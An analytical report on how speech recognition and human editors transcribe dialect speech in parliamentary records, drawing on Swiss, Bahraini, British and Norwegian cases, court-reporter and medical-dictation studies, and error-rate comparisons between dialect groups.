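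GPT-4o got all 72 names right with access to the finished record, which a parliament drafting today's debate doesn't have yet. In a check of 122 pieces of text, the search found the right passage 94% of the time. The correct names therefore mainly show that a language model can copy a name that a person has already spelled correctly, not that it could work out the spelling of a Bernese surname from a garbled draft.

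A parliament could give the model other documents, such as the agenda, the list of members and the bills under debate. Scripts of members' speeches would be even more useful. A president of the Grosser Rat des Kantons Bern has asked members to hand in their speeches beforehand to help the record's editors and the interpreters. But if a member departed from the script, the model might put back a sentence the member had decided not to say. Scripts also wouldn't help members who speak without one.

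GPT-4.1, a newer model, corrected fewer of the existing errors than GPT-4o did. It also kept changing verb forms, which sometimes introduced new errors.

The selection in the last step could also disadvantage some speakers. It removed 246 of the 801 hours (31%), based partly on Whisper's confidence, so it may have removed more speech from members whose dialects Whisper recognised less well. Timmel and colleagues don't break the discarded hours down by speaker, so their figures don't show whether this happened.

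### Dialect recognition in Swiss parliaments today

Several Swiss parliaments now use speech recognition for their records. Bern's parliament uses it during sessions. This helped the editing team cope with absences and a retirement, according to the *Tätigkeitsbericht 2025*, the annual report of the parliament's staff (Parlamentsdienste des Grossen Rates). The report has no figures on accuracy.

In the canton of Schwyz, where the rules make dialect the normal language of debate, a Swiss speech recogniser produces the first draft. Shafer and Berthele found that it handles local family names and place names poorly, and that staff have to revise the text extensively. The record appears about a month after the sitting, so editors have far more time to repair a bad draft than their colleagues at Westminster.

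The parliament of Basel-Landschaft uses software from the Swiss company recapp. In the debate on Landrat Basel-Landschaft's *Änderung der Geschäftsordnung des Landrats* (2025), the vice-chair of the committee that had examined the plan said that the software already handles longer, prepared speeches well, but that short spontaneous remarks and lively exchanges still need a lot of editing. One would expect this if prepared speeches are closer to written German. It also means that a member who mostly speaks spontaneously depends more on the editors than one who reads from a script.

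Members voted 72 to 0 to allow the software in committees, starting with a trial in two of them. Staff will continue to revise the text because the software misses irony and doesn't recognize all the place names. Committee meetings are confidential, so the parliament can't archive the audio, and the system will normally delete recordings after 90 days. Once a recording is deleted, nobody can compare the Standard German minutes with what a member said in dialect.

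Köniz, a municipality next to the city of Bern, tried recapp's software for three months in 2025, and the text of its record became more literal. Parlament Köniz's *Digitalisierung des Parlamentsbetriebs, Bericht zur Erfüllung von V2502 Postulat* (2026) explains that the minute-taker had previously chosen words more freely, especially when a speech was poorly structured. With the software, more repetitions and superfluous remarks stayed in, partly because the text also had to serve as subtitles. Some members found the wording clumsier. The change presumably most affected the people whose speeches the minute-taker used to tidy up the most.

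The trial saved the minute-taker only half an hour to an hour, though the staff expect this to rise to two hours. It may matter more for the archive, because Köniz had previously recorded its meetings only to write the minutes and had not kept the sound. The parliament's bureau recommended adopting the software together with a public audio archive like the one in the city of Bern. If members agree, Köniz will preserve its dialect speeches for the first time, as audio, while the software writes them down only in Standard German.

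### Bahrain's plan to replace dialect words

Arabic speakers also use local dialects in conversation and a formal standard in most official writing. In October 2024 the Shura Council, the upper house of Bahrain's parliament, set out a design for a drafting system in the IPU's *Hansard voice-to-text conversion and review* (2024). The software would transcribe the debate, identify the speakers and replace dialect words "with the correct ones". It would need a dictionary of Bahraini vocabulary. Editors would then check the text for accuracy and "fidelity to the original speech". This describes how the system should work and doesn't establish that the Council is using one.

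The Bern method doesn't produce dialect text either, but it translates sentences from one accepted form of German into another, while the Bahraini design treats a dialect word as something to correct. Replacing single words is also riskier than translating whole sentences, because a word can have several meanings and a dictionary entry alone can't show which one the speaker intended.

The Council lists the number and variety of Bahraini terms as a challenge and warns that tight deadlines could make editors less accurate. A hurried editor who sees a fluent sentence in formal Arabic may not suspect that the software has replaced a word. Highlighting each replacement and showing the original word beside it would let the editor check the doubtful ones first, but the design doesn't include this.

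The Council also plans to judge the system by how accurately the text matches "spoken content". The accuracy figure will depend on whether the reference transcript keeps the dialect words or is already in formal Arabic, so the Council would have to choose one of these before it could interpret the figure.

### Should the record be in the standard language?

Readability is the best argument for normalisation. Several members in Schwyz told Shafer and Berthele that written dialect was "unreadable", even though they speak it every day. In Köniz, members liked being able to read a dialect speech in Standard German. A French-speaking Bernese who learned Standard German at school would probably find written dialect even harder to read.

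Another argument for standard spelling is that it gives speakers equal dignity by hiding everyone's pronunciation. If editors spelled out a Glasgow member's vowels but not a Londoner's, the Glasgow member would look less educated, although both have an accent. This is a good reason to use standard spelling, but a weaker reason to replace dialect words. "Outwith" doesn't make anyone look uneducated, and the Scottish Parliament uses it in its own language policy.

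Searching is also easier when a word has only one spelling. The Scottish style guide keeps the Scots word but gives it a single spelling, so a search for "stushie" should find every use of it in the record. A search for "row" would still miss those uses, but the parliament could add a list of equivalents to its search engine.

The main argument against normalisation is that it can remove meaning. Members in Schwyz sometimes switch to Standard German for emphasis. One said in dialect that something had been overlooked, but used Standard German for "in der Hitze des Gefechts" ("in the heat of battle"). When the whole record is in Standard German, readers can't see the switch. Idioms are also hard to put into Standard German, because it is difficult to keep both the image and the sense. "Das schläckt kä Geiss wägg" literally means that no goat will lick it away, and roughly means "that's how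 it is".

Normalisation also removes dialect from the archive. Alexander warns linguists that Hansard is "entirely accurate as a record of Hansard" but not of what people said in Parliament. A researcher who wanted to know how members from Yorkshire spoke in 1950 could learn little from it. Parliaments can now preserve this evidence by keeping sound recordings, so deleting them is more serious where the written record is fully normalised.

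The fairness of normalisation depends partly on how many members it affects. In Schwyz almost everyone speaks dialect, so editors translate almost everyone's speech. The main exceptions are two members with a German background, elected in 2024, who speak Standard German. At Westminster most members speak something close to standard English, so the same editorial rule changes the words of only a few.

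The case for standard spelling is strong almost everywhere. Also replacing dialect words and grammar makes sense in Switzerland, where hardly anyone wants to read a debate in dialect, but it is harder to justify in Scotland or England, where most readers could understand the original or look up the occasional word.

### When does editing become misreporting?

The Scottish Parliament's *Changes and corrections to the Official Report* bans changes to a speaker's meaning, and this ban could apply to editors and software as well as to speakers. Someone who knows the dialect could test an edit by listening to the recording and then reading the published sentence. If the two differ on what the member claimed or promised, whom it concerned, when it applied or how certain the member was, the edit is misreporting.

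Here is how the test would work on some examples. The third comes from the Bern corpus and the rest are invented.

| Spoken | Published | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The road needs repaired | The road needs to be repaired | Acceptable: the claim is the same |
| There was a stushie | There was a row | Acceptable, but unnecessary where readers know the word |
| *ehr* ("you") | *er* ("he") | Misreporting: the sentence is about someone else |
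| They be closing the ward early | They are closing the ward early | Misreporting: a regular practice may look like a single event |
| I might could support the bill | I can support the bill | Misreporting: the member sounds more certain |
| I doubt the bridge will close (Scots) | I doubt the bridge will close | Misreporting for readers who don't know Scots |

In the last example, the published sentence is identical to the spoken one, so the word error rate is zero. But in Scots, "I doubt" can mean "I expect" or "I'm afraid", and here the member is predicting that the bridge will close. Most readers elsewhere would understand the opposite. "I'm afraid the bridge will close" would be a more faithful report, so a literal transcript is not always the safest choice for a dialect speaker.

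The test works only if the person applying it knows the dialect. An editor from London could easily approve the sentence about the bridge, and a language model that sees only the text might do the same. If nobody on the staff knows the dialect, an editor can ask the member.

Parliaments also need to compare edits between speakers. If editors always changed a Scottish member's "outwith" to "outside" but left a London member's "going forward" alone, both sentences would pass the test because their meaning is intact, but only the Scottish member would have lost their own words.

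## Do human editors remove the inequality?

Human editors remove most of the errors in a machine draft, which makes every member's record more accurate. To make the records equally accurate, editors would also have to catch a larger share of the errors in the worse drafts. Nobody seems to have measured whether parliamentary editors do this. The closest evidence, from courts, hospitals and experiments, is mixed.

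### How well do professionals transcribe dialect?

People also transcribe some dialects badly, so a parliament that gave up speech recognition wouldn't necessarily treat all speakers equally. Jones, Kalbfeld and colleagues (2019), in *Testifying While Black*, tested court reporters in Philadelphia on African American English. Court reporters need 95% or 98% accuracy to qualify, depending on the certifying body, but the tests don't measure how well they transcribe nonstandard dialects.

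Jones and Kalbfeld describe the experiment in a blog post also called *Testifying While Black*. Nine native speakers of the dialect, from Philadelphia, Harlem and Jersey City, recorded 83 sentences taken from real speech. Twenty-seven working reporters, a third of the city's official pool, heard each sentence twice, then had ten seconds to finish writing it down and to paraphrase it in "classroom English". The reporters said the sound was better than in court and the voices were like those they heard there.

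The court reporters got 82.9% of the words right, but only 59.5% of the sentences entirely right. The errors changed the content of 31% of the 2,241 transcriptions, a figure that the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *Study shows court reporters transcribe testimony by African Americans incorrectly* (2019) also reports. "He don't be in that neighborhood" became "We going to be in this neighborhood", which gets the person wrong and drops the negative. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reported that 11% of the transcriptions were gibberish.

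The sentences came without context, and the researchers chose them for their dialect features, so errors are probably less frequent in ordinary testimony. The 95% standard also comes from a different test, based mainly on the speech of lawyers and judges. The study therefore shows that these professionals transcribed the dialect poorly, but it doesn't measure the difference in error rates between black and white witnesses.

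Parliamentary editors can replay a sentence as often as they like, which helps if they misheard it but not if they don't know the dialect's grammar. The court reporters paraphrased only about a third of the sentences correctly, and some wrote down every word of a sentence correctly and still misunderstood it. An editor who rewrites dialect in standard grammar could make the same mistake and turn a correct machine draft into a wrong official record.

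### Why wrong words survive a check

An editor who works from a machine draft reads a version of each sentence before deciding what the speaker said. Harrington explains that this can cause "priming", in which people hear the words they expect to hear. The effect is strongest when the sound is poor. In one case Harrington describes, police thought a recording was about the weight of drugs, but an independent expert found that the speakers were discussing how much they could lift in the gym.

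Priming also matters when the sound is good. In a pilot study cited in *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors*, fewer than half of the people checking machine transcripts of clear recordings corrected wrong place names and pronouns. Both kinds of error could easily occur in a speech about a constituency.

The same paper estimates how many errors are hard to spot. A version of Whisper transcribed recordings of thirteen young men from Bradford and Leicester in conversation, with errors in about 10% of the text. Of the wrong words, 26.5% made sense in the sentence, sounded like what the speaker had said and changed the meaning. That is roughly three such errors a minute. Not all of them were serious, but one turned "I did look at that" into "I didn't look at that". Three researchers with phonetic training corrected the drafts one after another, and still missed several errors in the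 early rounds.

Recognisers seldom leave a visible gap, which should be easier for an editor to catch than a plausible wrong word. The researchers found 69 passages in these recordings that they couldn't make out themselves. The software wrote words for 57 of them and left out the other 12 without marking the omission. It also dropped eleven seconds of clear speech, about 50 words. An editor would have to listen to the recording to discover this.

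Editors may also trust the software too much and discount information that contradicts it, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls "automation bias". *Augmentation or erosion?*, a medical review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists assessed mammograms after seeing what they believed was an AI's suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of the least experienced radiologists fell from 80% to 20%, and that of the most experienced from 82% to 46%. Checking a transcript is a different task, however, and the review found no direct test of whether fluent text makes the bias worse.

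Machine errors may also be easier to notice than human ones. *Beyond Human-Only* (2024), a study of translation, found that editors changed human translations less than machine translations. The study suggests that unfamiliar patterns in machine text may draw attention to its errors. Another possible explanation is that the human translations needed fewer corrections.

### Do reviewers listen again?

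The IPU's procedure has editors compare the text with the audio twice, but neither the IPU nor the parliaments that describe their systems say how much of the recording the editors actually replay.

Transcripts that are meant to be checked may not be. In the House of Lords Public Services Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2025), the linguist Kate Haworth describes a police force in England or Wales whose typists sent interview transcripts to officers with a note saying "Please check". The officers believed that the typists were responsible for the transcripts' accuracy and that officers shouldn't change them. Haworth thought there was a real possibility that nobody was checking them.

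*Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition* (Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann, 2025) reports an experiment in which 60 people, working in groups of three, corrected the German captions of a ten-minute video as it played, with no time to replay anything. They reduced the average word error rate from 9.3% to 6.2%, removing only a third of the errors. They also answered fewer questions about the video correctly than people who had only watched it (4.0 compared with 5.5), and many said that they couldn't follow the content while looking for mistakes.

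Most of these people were computer science students. Parliamentary editors, who can pause the recording, should do much better. But an editor hurrying to meet Westminster's three-hour deadline may also concentrate on individual words and miss that a sentence contradicts the rest of the speech.

Forensic experts reduce priming by listening before they see anyone else's version and by making several drafts. This is slow. Ordinary transcription takes four to ten times the length of the recording, according to *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors*, so a fresh transcript of a five-minute speech would take 20 to 50 minutes. A parliament could still make fresh transcripts for disputed passages, or for speakers whose AI drafts are usually poor.

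### The errors that remain: an example

Suppose two members, A and B, each speak 10,000 words. The drafts have error rates of 5% for A and 10% for B. The number of errors in the published record is

words × draft error rate × (1 − share of errors caught)

If editors catch 90% of the errors in both drafts, A is left with 10,000 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 50 errors and B with 10,000 × 0.10 × 0.1 = 100. The difference shrinks from 500 errors to 50, but B still has twice as many as A. For B to have only 50, editors would have to catch 95% of the errors in B's draft.

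The result depends on how the editors divide their time.

| How editors work | Corrections for A | Corrections for B | Errors left for A | Errors left for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They catch 90% of errors in each draft | 450 | 900 | 50 | 100 |
| They have time for 450 corrections in each draft | 450 | 450 | 50 | 550 |
| They continue until both texts are equally accurate | 450 | 950 | 50 | 50 |

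If editors have time for only 450 corrections in each draft, B ends up with eleven times as many errors as A, compared with twice as many in the drafts. Human review would make the inequality worse in relative terms. This case is extreme, since a conscientious editor would probably spend longer on a bad draft, but a parliament that allows the same time for every speech comes closer to it.

Equal accuracy would take 950 corrections for B. At ten seconds each, that is about 2 hours 40 minutes, compared with 1 hour 15 minutes for A, not counting listening time. The real difference may be larger, because editors are most likely to overlook the last errors. Frappier and Evraire report that editing effort at Canada's House of Commons already "remains high", so the extra time could be hard to find.

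Kuhn and colleagues cite earlier research which found that correcting a draft is more efficient than typing from scratch only when the error rate is below 30%. Brazil's Chamber of Deputies has had rates of up to 50%. If one member's drafts are regularly that bad, an editor could save time by typing that member's speeches from the recording.

An overall accuracy target doesn't remove the inequality. In *Law Reporting*, Sackman (2025) said on behalf of the UK's Ministry of Justice that suppliers of Crown Court transcripts must be 99.5% accurate and that the ministry was aiming for a similar level with AI. Suppose ten people speak for the same length of time in a trial. If the transcript has an error rate of 0.3% for nine of them and 2.3% for the tenth, the average is 0.5% and the transcript meets the target, even though the tenth person has nearly eight times as many errors as each of the others.

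### Hospital editors who closed a gap

Medical dictation provides the best evidence that editors can make unequal drafts equal. In *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (2018), Zhou, Blackley and colleagues followed 217 notes by 144 doctors at two American healthcare organisations. Software drafted each note, a professional transcriptionist corrected it, and the doctor reviewed and signed it. The error rate was 7.4% in the drafts, 0.4% after the transcriptionists' corrections and 0.3% in the signed notes.

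| Average error rate | Draft | After transcriptionist | Signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeons | 6.0% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Other specialties | 8.1% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Organisation A | 7.6% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Organisation B | 6.6% | 0.7% | 0.6% |

The surgeons had significantly better drafts than their colleagues, but after transcriptionists corrected them, the two groups had the same error rate. The transcriptionists must have caught a larger share of the errors in the worse drafts, about 95% compared with 93%. Member B would need editors to do the same. Editors can therefore reduce the ratio between speakers' error rates, and the assumption of an equal catch rate may be too pessimistic for professionals with enough time. Half of these notes came back within about an hour, though some took more than a day.

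A gap can also appear during editing. The two organisations used the same software, and their drafts didn't differ significantly, but after correction B's notes had more than twice the error rate of A's. The cause could be different transcriptionists or a different mix of notes. A parliament that tested only its recogniser could miss such a gap.

Zhou and colleagues compared specialties and types of note but not accents, and each doctor dictated alone. Their error rates after correction may also be too low. The people who made the reference transcripts could see the corrected notes, so they could have been primed to repeat a transcriptionist's mistake. When two annotators marked errors independently, each missed about a fifth of the errors the other found, though most of these were minor.

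The transcriptionists reduced missing words by 94% and errors from unclear pronunciation, such as "defined" for "to find a", by 93%. For these professionals, then, a plausible wrong word was almost as easy to catch as a missing one. They also cut the number of errors that could have affected a patient's care from 468 to 41, but such errors made up a larger share of those that remained (8.9%, up from 5.7%). A parliament that counts the remaining errors without assessing how serious they are could overlook a similar shift.

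### Who can ask for a correction?

After publication, finding an error is largely up to the people whose words are in the record. Their rights depend on their role.

| Person | Examples of what the rules allow |
|---|---|
| Member | In the Scottish Parliament, can report transcription mistakes within 20 working days. In the House of Commons, can correct their own factual errors |
| Minister | Can correct factual errors in the Commons in the same way as other members |
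| Witness | Has 20 working days in the Scottish Parliament, or 14 days from receiving the transcript in the House of Lords committee that heard Haworth |
| Member of the public whom a speaker quotes | The Scottish deadline and the Lords committee's notice cover only members and witnesses |

A minister who makes a factual correction to a figure accepts having said the wrong one. If the software transcribed the figure wrongly, the member needs the reporters to change the text, because a factual correction would suggest that the member made the mistake.

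The Lords committee publishes its transcripts before members and witnesses have had the chance to correct them. A notice on the first page tells anyone who quotes the text, such as a newspaper, to make this clear.

Speakers aren't very good at checking their own words. The doctors in Zhou and colleagues' study removed only 29% of the errors that the transcriptionists had left. They signed 16 notes without filling in the blanks that marked words the transcriptionist couldn't make out, and in three of these the missing word was clinically significant. If members A and B also caught 29% of their remaining errors, A's errors would fall from 50 to about 36 and B's from 100 to 71, so B would still have twice as many errors as A after correcting twice as many.

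Members may take more care than doctors, because opponents can quote the record against them, and many have staff to help. A witness who appears once is less likely to have that help. Someone who gave evidence in a second language may also find it hard to notice a small change in the text.

People quoted by a member are in the weakest position to get errors corrected. If a member reads out a constituent's letter and the draft has the wrong name or drops a "not", the constituent may miss the error because they never see the transcript. A constituent who does notice can write to the member or to the reporters, but depends on their goodwill.

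### Do editors who know the voices do better?

Parliamentary editors could reply that general studies underestimate them, because most participants in those studies were listening to strangers. Editors may hear the same few hundred members for years, and learn how each one pronounces "bus" and which villages each one talks about. Harrington lists familiarity with the speaker's language, dialect and accent among the skills transcribers need. If this knowledge helps most with the accents that the recogniser handles worst, it would help editors catch a larger share of the errors in the poorest drafts.

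The Philadelphia experiment is a reason for caution. The court reporters said they regularly heard voices like these at work, but more experienced reporters didn't do significantly better. Black reporters didn't significantly outperform white ones either, though Jones and Kalbfeld found weak evidence that black reporters understood the accents better while still struggling with the grammar. With only 27 reporters, the study could have missed a modest benefit from experience.

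Years of exposure may also teach little if nobody points out the mistakes. Court reporters officially should ask when they don't understand, but Jones and Kalbfeld say that in practice courts strongly discourage it. Parliamentary editors have better opportunities to learn, because they can replay the recording, ask the member, and hear members' complaints. One white court reporter understood every instance of the dialect's stressed "been", which marks something that happened long ago. People can evidently learn such features, and Jones has helped develop training in them for transcribers.

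Knowing the members' voices doesn't help with witnesses, who may appear only once, or with new members for a while after an election. It can also mislead an editor. One who has heard a member oppose a bypass for ten years will expect to hear the same again. If the member says "I now support the bypass" and the draft has "I don't support the bypass", that editor may be the least likely to replay the sentence.

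## Did training on parliamentary speech help dialect speakers in Norway?

Training a recogniser on speeches from Norway's parliament, the Storting, reduced errors for speakers from all twelve dialect areas tested. Most of the areas with the highest error rates improved more than Oslo did, but a clear gap remained. Norway is a strong test because it has no official spoken standard and members speak their own dialects in the chamber, so recordings of debates contain the variation that a recogniser has to learn.

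### Many dialects and two written standards

Norwegian has two written standards with equal official status. Bokmål is close to the Oslo dialect and was influenced by Danish. Nynorsk is closer to several rural dialects, especially on the west coast, and about 13% of pupils write it. Speakers of different dialects understand each other, but their pronunciation, vocabulary and grammar vary widely. For example, "who" is *hvem* in Bokmål and *kven* in Nynorsk. *Whispering in Norwegian* (Kummervold, de la Rosa and colleagues, 2024) mentions a collection of dialect recordings with 38 pronunciations of the word.

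The Storting's official record uses the written standard that each member prefers. A recogniser therefore has to transcribe speech in the member's dialect into that standard. The dialect doesn't always indicate the standard, since a member with an Oslo dialect may prefer Nynorsk. Kummervold and colleagues argue that the written standard should not depend on the speaker's dialect.

Both standards also allow alternative forms of many words. For example, *vet* and *veit* both mean "know". If the draft uses one form and the reference transcript uses the other, the difference counts as an error, so error rates make Norwegian drafts look somewhat worse than they are.

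### Building the corpus

The National Library of Norway created the Norwegian Parliamentary Speech Corpus so that developers could train recognisers on unscripted speech. *The Norwegian Parliamentary Speech Corpus* (Solberg and Ortiz, 2022) describes about 140 hours of recordings from 41 days of debate in 2017 and 2018, or 126 hours without pauses. The Storting's stenographers helped the Library find meetings with plenty of unscripted speech and varied vocabulary. Anyone may use the corpus for any purpose.

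Google's recogniser produced a first draft in Bokmål. A program then replaced words in the draft with those from the official record wherever the two had similar words in the same place. Trained linguists and philologists corrected the result against the recording, and a colleague checked it by listening again. Starting from a machine draft may have primed the transcribers to miss some of its errors, though the second listener should have caught some of these.

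According to the Norwegian Language Bank's *Norwegian Parliamentary Speech Corpus version 2.0*, the transcribers spelled a non-standard noun, verb or adjective roughly as the member said it and recorded a standard equivalent beside it. They always used the standard spelling for small grammatical words, but marked those whose pronunciation was very different. Researchers can therefore score a draft against either the dialect words or their standard equivalents.

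The Nynorsk transcripts contain many more of these marked words. One reason is that the Nynorsk standard excludes much of the vocabulary from Low German, although people in Nynorsk areas use it in speech. A member might say *opprettholde* ("sustain"), which Nynorsk doesn't allow, and the corpus gives *halde ved lag* as the equivalent. A recogniser that correctly transcribes the spoken word can therefore produce incorrect Nynorsk.

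One linguist labelled each speaker's dialect by listening to their longest sentence and choosing one of five regions: east, west, south, north or Trøndelag, the area around Trondheim. If a speaker mixed dialects, the linguist chose the one that seemed dominant. This is more reliable than guessing a speaker's dialect from their constituency, but five regions are too few to show differences within, say, western Norway.

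### The 2022 experiment

Solberg and Ortiz started with an older type of recogniser with separate acoustic and language models. They trained the acoustic model on 300 hours of people reading sentences aloud. The recogniser's error rate was 2.9% on similar read sentences, but 40.6% on debates in the Storting.

They then fine-tuned the acoustic model (trained it further) on the parliamentary corpus and left the language model, which was built from newspaper text, unchanged. The error rate on debates fell to 17.8%. Since nothing else had changed, the improvement must have come from the way the recogniser handled sound.

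The dialect comparison used recordings from outside parliament, in which 229 native speakers, about 19 from each of 12 dialect areas, talked for two minutes on a subject of their choice. The recogniser therefore couldn't benefit from its training on members' voices or the usual phrases of a debate. With training on parliamentary speech, the average error rate fell from 48.4% to 37.3%.

The table lists the areas from highest to lowest error rate before fine-tuning. The last column is the reduction as a share of that rate.

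| Dialect area | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trøndelag | 55.8% | 41.4% | 26% |
| Sogn og Fjordane | 55.0% | 41.0% | 25% |
| Brønnøysund | 52.6% | 40.0% | 24% |
| Møre og Romsdal | 52.5% | 39.1% | 26% |
| Rogaland-Hordaland | 50.2% | 41.6% | 17% |
| Nordland | 49.1% | 38.0% | 23% |
| Rogaland-Bergen | 48.5% | 39.0% | 20% |
| Troms | 47.1% | 36.3% | 23% |
| Agder | 44.9% | 33.4% | 26% |
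| Finnmark | 42.9% | 34.2% | 20% |
| Østlandet (eastern Norway) | 42.3% | 32.6% | 23% |
| Oslo | 39.0% | 31.3% | 20% |

These error rates are far too high for a usable draft. At 150 words a minute, the transcript of a speaker from Trøndelag would still have had about 62 errors a minute, down from 84. The experiment is useful today mainly for its comparison between dialects.

### Was the effect "democratizing"?

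Solberg and Ortiz write that training on the corpus had a "democratizing" effect, because dialects with higher error rates generally improved more. The gap in error rates between the best and worst areas narrowed from 16.8 to 10.3 percentage points. The ratio between those rates fell less, from 1.4 to 1.3.

Rogaland-Hordaland, on the west coast, is a large exception to the pattern. It started with the fifth-highest error rate but improved by only 17%, less than any other area and less than Oslo's 20%. As a result, it replaced Trøndelag as the area with the highest error rate. Agder, in the south, started with one of the lower rates and improved as much as Trøndelag.

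Across the twelve areas, the correlation between the original error rate and the relative improvement is 0.46. With so few areas, it would have to be about 0.58 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The data therefore give some support to Solberg and Ortiz's conclusion but do not establish it.

Solberg and Ortiz support this with another calculation. Error rates varied between areas by 10.9% of their average before fine-tuning and by 9.8% afterwards. The number of recorded utterances per area varied by 10.0% of its average, which they treat as the amount of variation to expect. They note that the variation in error rates was above this level before fine-tuning and just below it afterwards.

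But this is not a test of significance. Chance differences in error rates depend on how many people and utterances each area has and how much the speakers within an area differ, not on whether the areas have equal numbers of utterances. If every area had exactly 382 utterances, the second figure would be zero, but the error rates would still differ by chance. A proper test would repeatedly resample the speakers in each area and see how often the gap narrowed.

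It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from exposure to dialect. The original training recordings were of people reading Bokmål aloud, so the parliamentary corpus added hesitations, restarts and unscripted sentences as well as dialects. Oslo speakers presumably gained mostly from the unscripted speech, because their dialect is already close to Bokmål. If their 20% improvement roughly reflects that gain, exposure to dialect added at most about six percentage points to the improvement for speakers from other areas.

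The amount of training speech from a region doesn't explain the results either. According to the Language Bank's figures, western speakers contributed 27% of the training sentences and speakers from Trøndelag 9%, yet recognition improved more for speakers from Trøndelag than for those from any of the western areas. Error reductions within the western areas ranged from 17% to 26%. A parliament that checked only the share of "western" speech in its training data could easily miss a group whose speech the recogniser still transcribed badly.

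A narrower gap between dialects isn't enough if recognition gets worse for all of them. In a further version of the recogniser, Solberg and Ortiz replaced the newspaper-based language model with one built from the training transcripts, including those of debates. Error rates then varied less between dialects but rose in all twelve areas. On the Storting's own debates, however, the new language model lowered the error rate from 17.8% to 15.9%. A parliament should therefore test language models on its own debates before choosing one.

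### Bokmål and Nynorsk in the chamber

The 2022 experiment compared dialects outside parliament. *Boosting Norwegian Automatic Speech Recognition* (de la Rosa, Braaten and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to comparing groups of members. It tested newer recognisers on debates from the same corpus. These recognisers had learned general features of speech from large collections of untranscribed recordings, so they needed less transcribed speech.

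Training on local parliamentary speech still greatly reduced errors. One recogniser had an error rate of 19.4% on the debates when all its transcribed training speech was read aloud. The rate fell to 7.6% for the same design when the researchers added the parliamentary corpus.

The best error rates were 5.8% for speeches by members who use Bokmål and 11.5%, about twice as high, for those by members who use Nynorsk. At 150 words a minute, that is about 9 errors a minute for a Bokmål user and 17 for a Nynorsk user. Some of the Nynorsk errors may be acceptable alternative forms. The corpus had only 13 hours of Nynorsk for training, compared with 89 hours of Bokmål, and the researchers had to use machine translation to produce more.

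An average over all members can hide this gap. De la Rosa and colleagues trained a smaller and a larger recogniser on the same transcribed speech in both standards. These are the recognisers' error rates without a separate language model.

| Recogniser | All debates | Bokmål | Nynorsk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 9.6% | 8.9% | 16.5% |
| Larger | 9.0% | 7.1% | 27.0% |

A parliament that looked only at the average would choose the larger one, and members who use Nynorsk would have almost four times as many errors in their transcripts as their colleagues. Nynorsk made up only about a tenth of the test recordings, so even a large increase in its error rate hardly affected the average.

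De la Rosa and colleagues also compared regions and found virtually no difference, but they used read speech for that comparison. People reading a Bokmål sentence aloud use few of their own dialect words, so the result doesn't show that members from different regions would get equally good drafts.

### From 126 hours to 5,190

Careful transcription is expensive, so the Library later made a much larger collection without it. The Norwegian Language Bank's *Stortinget Speech Corpus version 1.0* has 5,190 hours of debate by 729 speakers, with text taken from the official record. Software transcribed the recordings, found the most similar passage in the record, and kept the audio and passage if the similarity score was above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

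This provided about forty times as much speech, but the text does not always match what members said. In the Language Bank's example, the record omits the presiding officer's announcement of the agenda and the first item of business. A recogniser trained on such pairs also learns to edit speech as the stenographers did. That is useful for drafting a record, but where stenographers replaced dialect words, the recogniser may learn to replace them too.

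As with the Bernese corpus, this selection may have removed more speech from members whose dialects the software transcribed badly. The dialect labels are also less reliable than those in the smaller corpus, because the Library inferred them from the county where a member was born and the county the member represented. Someone born in Oslo who grew up in Tromsø could easily have the wrong label.

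The larger corpus became part of the training data for NB-Whisper, the Library's Norwegian version of Whisper. Kummervold and colleagues trained OpenAI's model on 22,184 hours of Norwegian, mostly subtitled programmes from the public broadcaster NRK. They then used the trained model to find and delete segments where the text didn't match the audio, and trained it further on the remaining 6,078 hours. Parliamentary speech made up about a tenth of the first set and slightly less of the second.

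On one collection of read Bokmål, the error rate was 6.6%, compared with 10.4% for OpenAI's large-v3. On read Nynorsk, it was 12.6%, compared with 30.0%. These are large improvements, especially for Nynorsk, but they may be mostly due to the subtitles and audiobooks. Kummervold and colleagues give no results by dialect.

### The National Library's comparison of systems

The best source for dialect results is *Status for norsk talegjenkjenning* ("The state of Norwegian speech recognition"), a January 2024 report by Solberg, Røsok and colleagues. They tested recognisers on ten hours of NRK radio and television with 360 people from five dialect regions, and prepared reference transcripts of all of it in both written standards of Norwegian. The gaps in this table are the differences, in percentage points, between the highest and lowest regional error rates.

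| System | Bokmål error rate | Regional gap | Nynorsk error rate | Regional gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NB-Whisper Verbatim | 11.9% | 3.1 | 21.6% | 9.3 |
| NB-Whisper | 18.7% | 4.5–6.6 | 29.5% | 14.4 |
| Google's newer system | 20.8% | 12.8 | – | – |
| Microsoft | 24.6% | 1.6 | – | – |
| OpenAI's Whisper (large) | 30.2% | 4.5–6.6 | 53.5% | 9.3–14.4 |

NB-Whisper Verbatim is the version the Library trained further on the small, carefully transcribed parliamentary corpus. It had the lowest error rates and a smaller regional gap than the main version, which supports the idea that parliamentary speech helps with dialects. But the extra training also made it write down every word, which lowers its word error rate. The main version often leaves out repetitions and filler words, and these omissions count as errors here even though an editor would remove the words anyway.

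Microsoft's system had the smallest differences in error rate between regions in Bokmål, but its average error rate was twice that of NB-Whisper Verbatim, the Library's system. Because the regional differences were so much smaller than this gap, every region would have had better Bokmål drafts from NB-Whisper Verbatim.

Surprisingly, most systems had relatively high Bokmål error rates for speakers from eastern Norway, whose dialects tend to be close to Bokmål. Solberg and colleagues suspect that the eastern recordings were simply harder to transcribe. When they left out the quarter of segments with the most errors, the eastern disadvantage disappeared and Trøndelag had the highest error rate with most systems. This supports their explanation, but leaving out those segments could also have removed the ones where dialect caused the most errors.

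In Nynorsk transcripts, speakers from the west and south-west had the lowest error rates, while those from the east and Trøndelag had higher ones. This pattern remained when the researchers left out the worst segments. Who gets the poorest drafts therefore depends partly on the written standard. A member from Oslo who prefers Nynorsk would probably get a worse draft than one from the west coast with the same preference, because the training data link Nynorsk with western voices.

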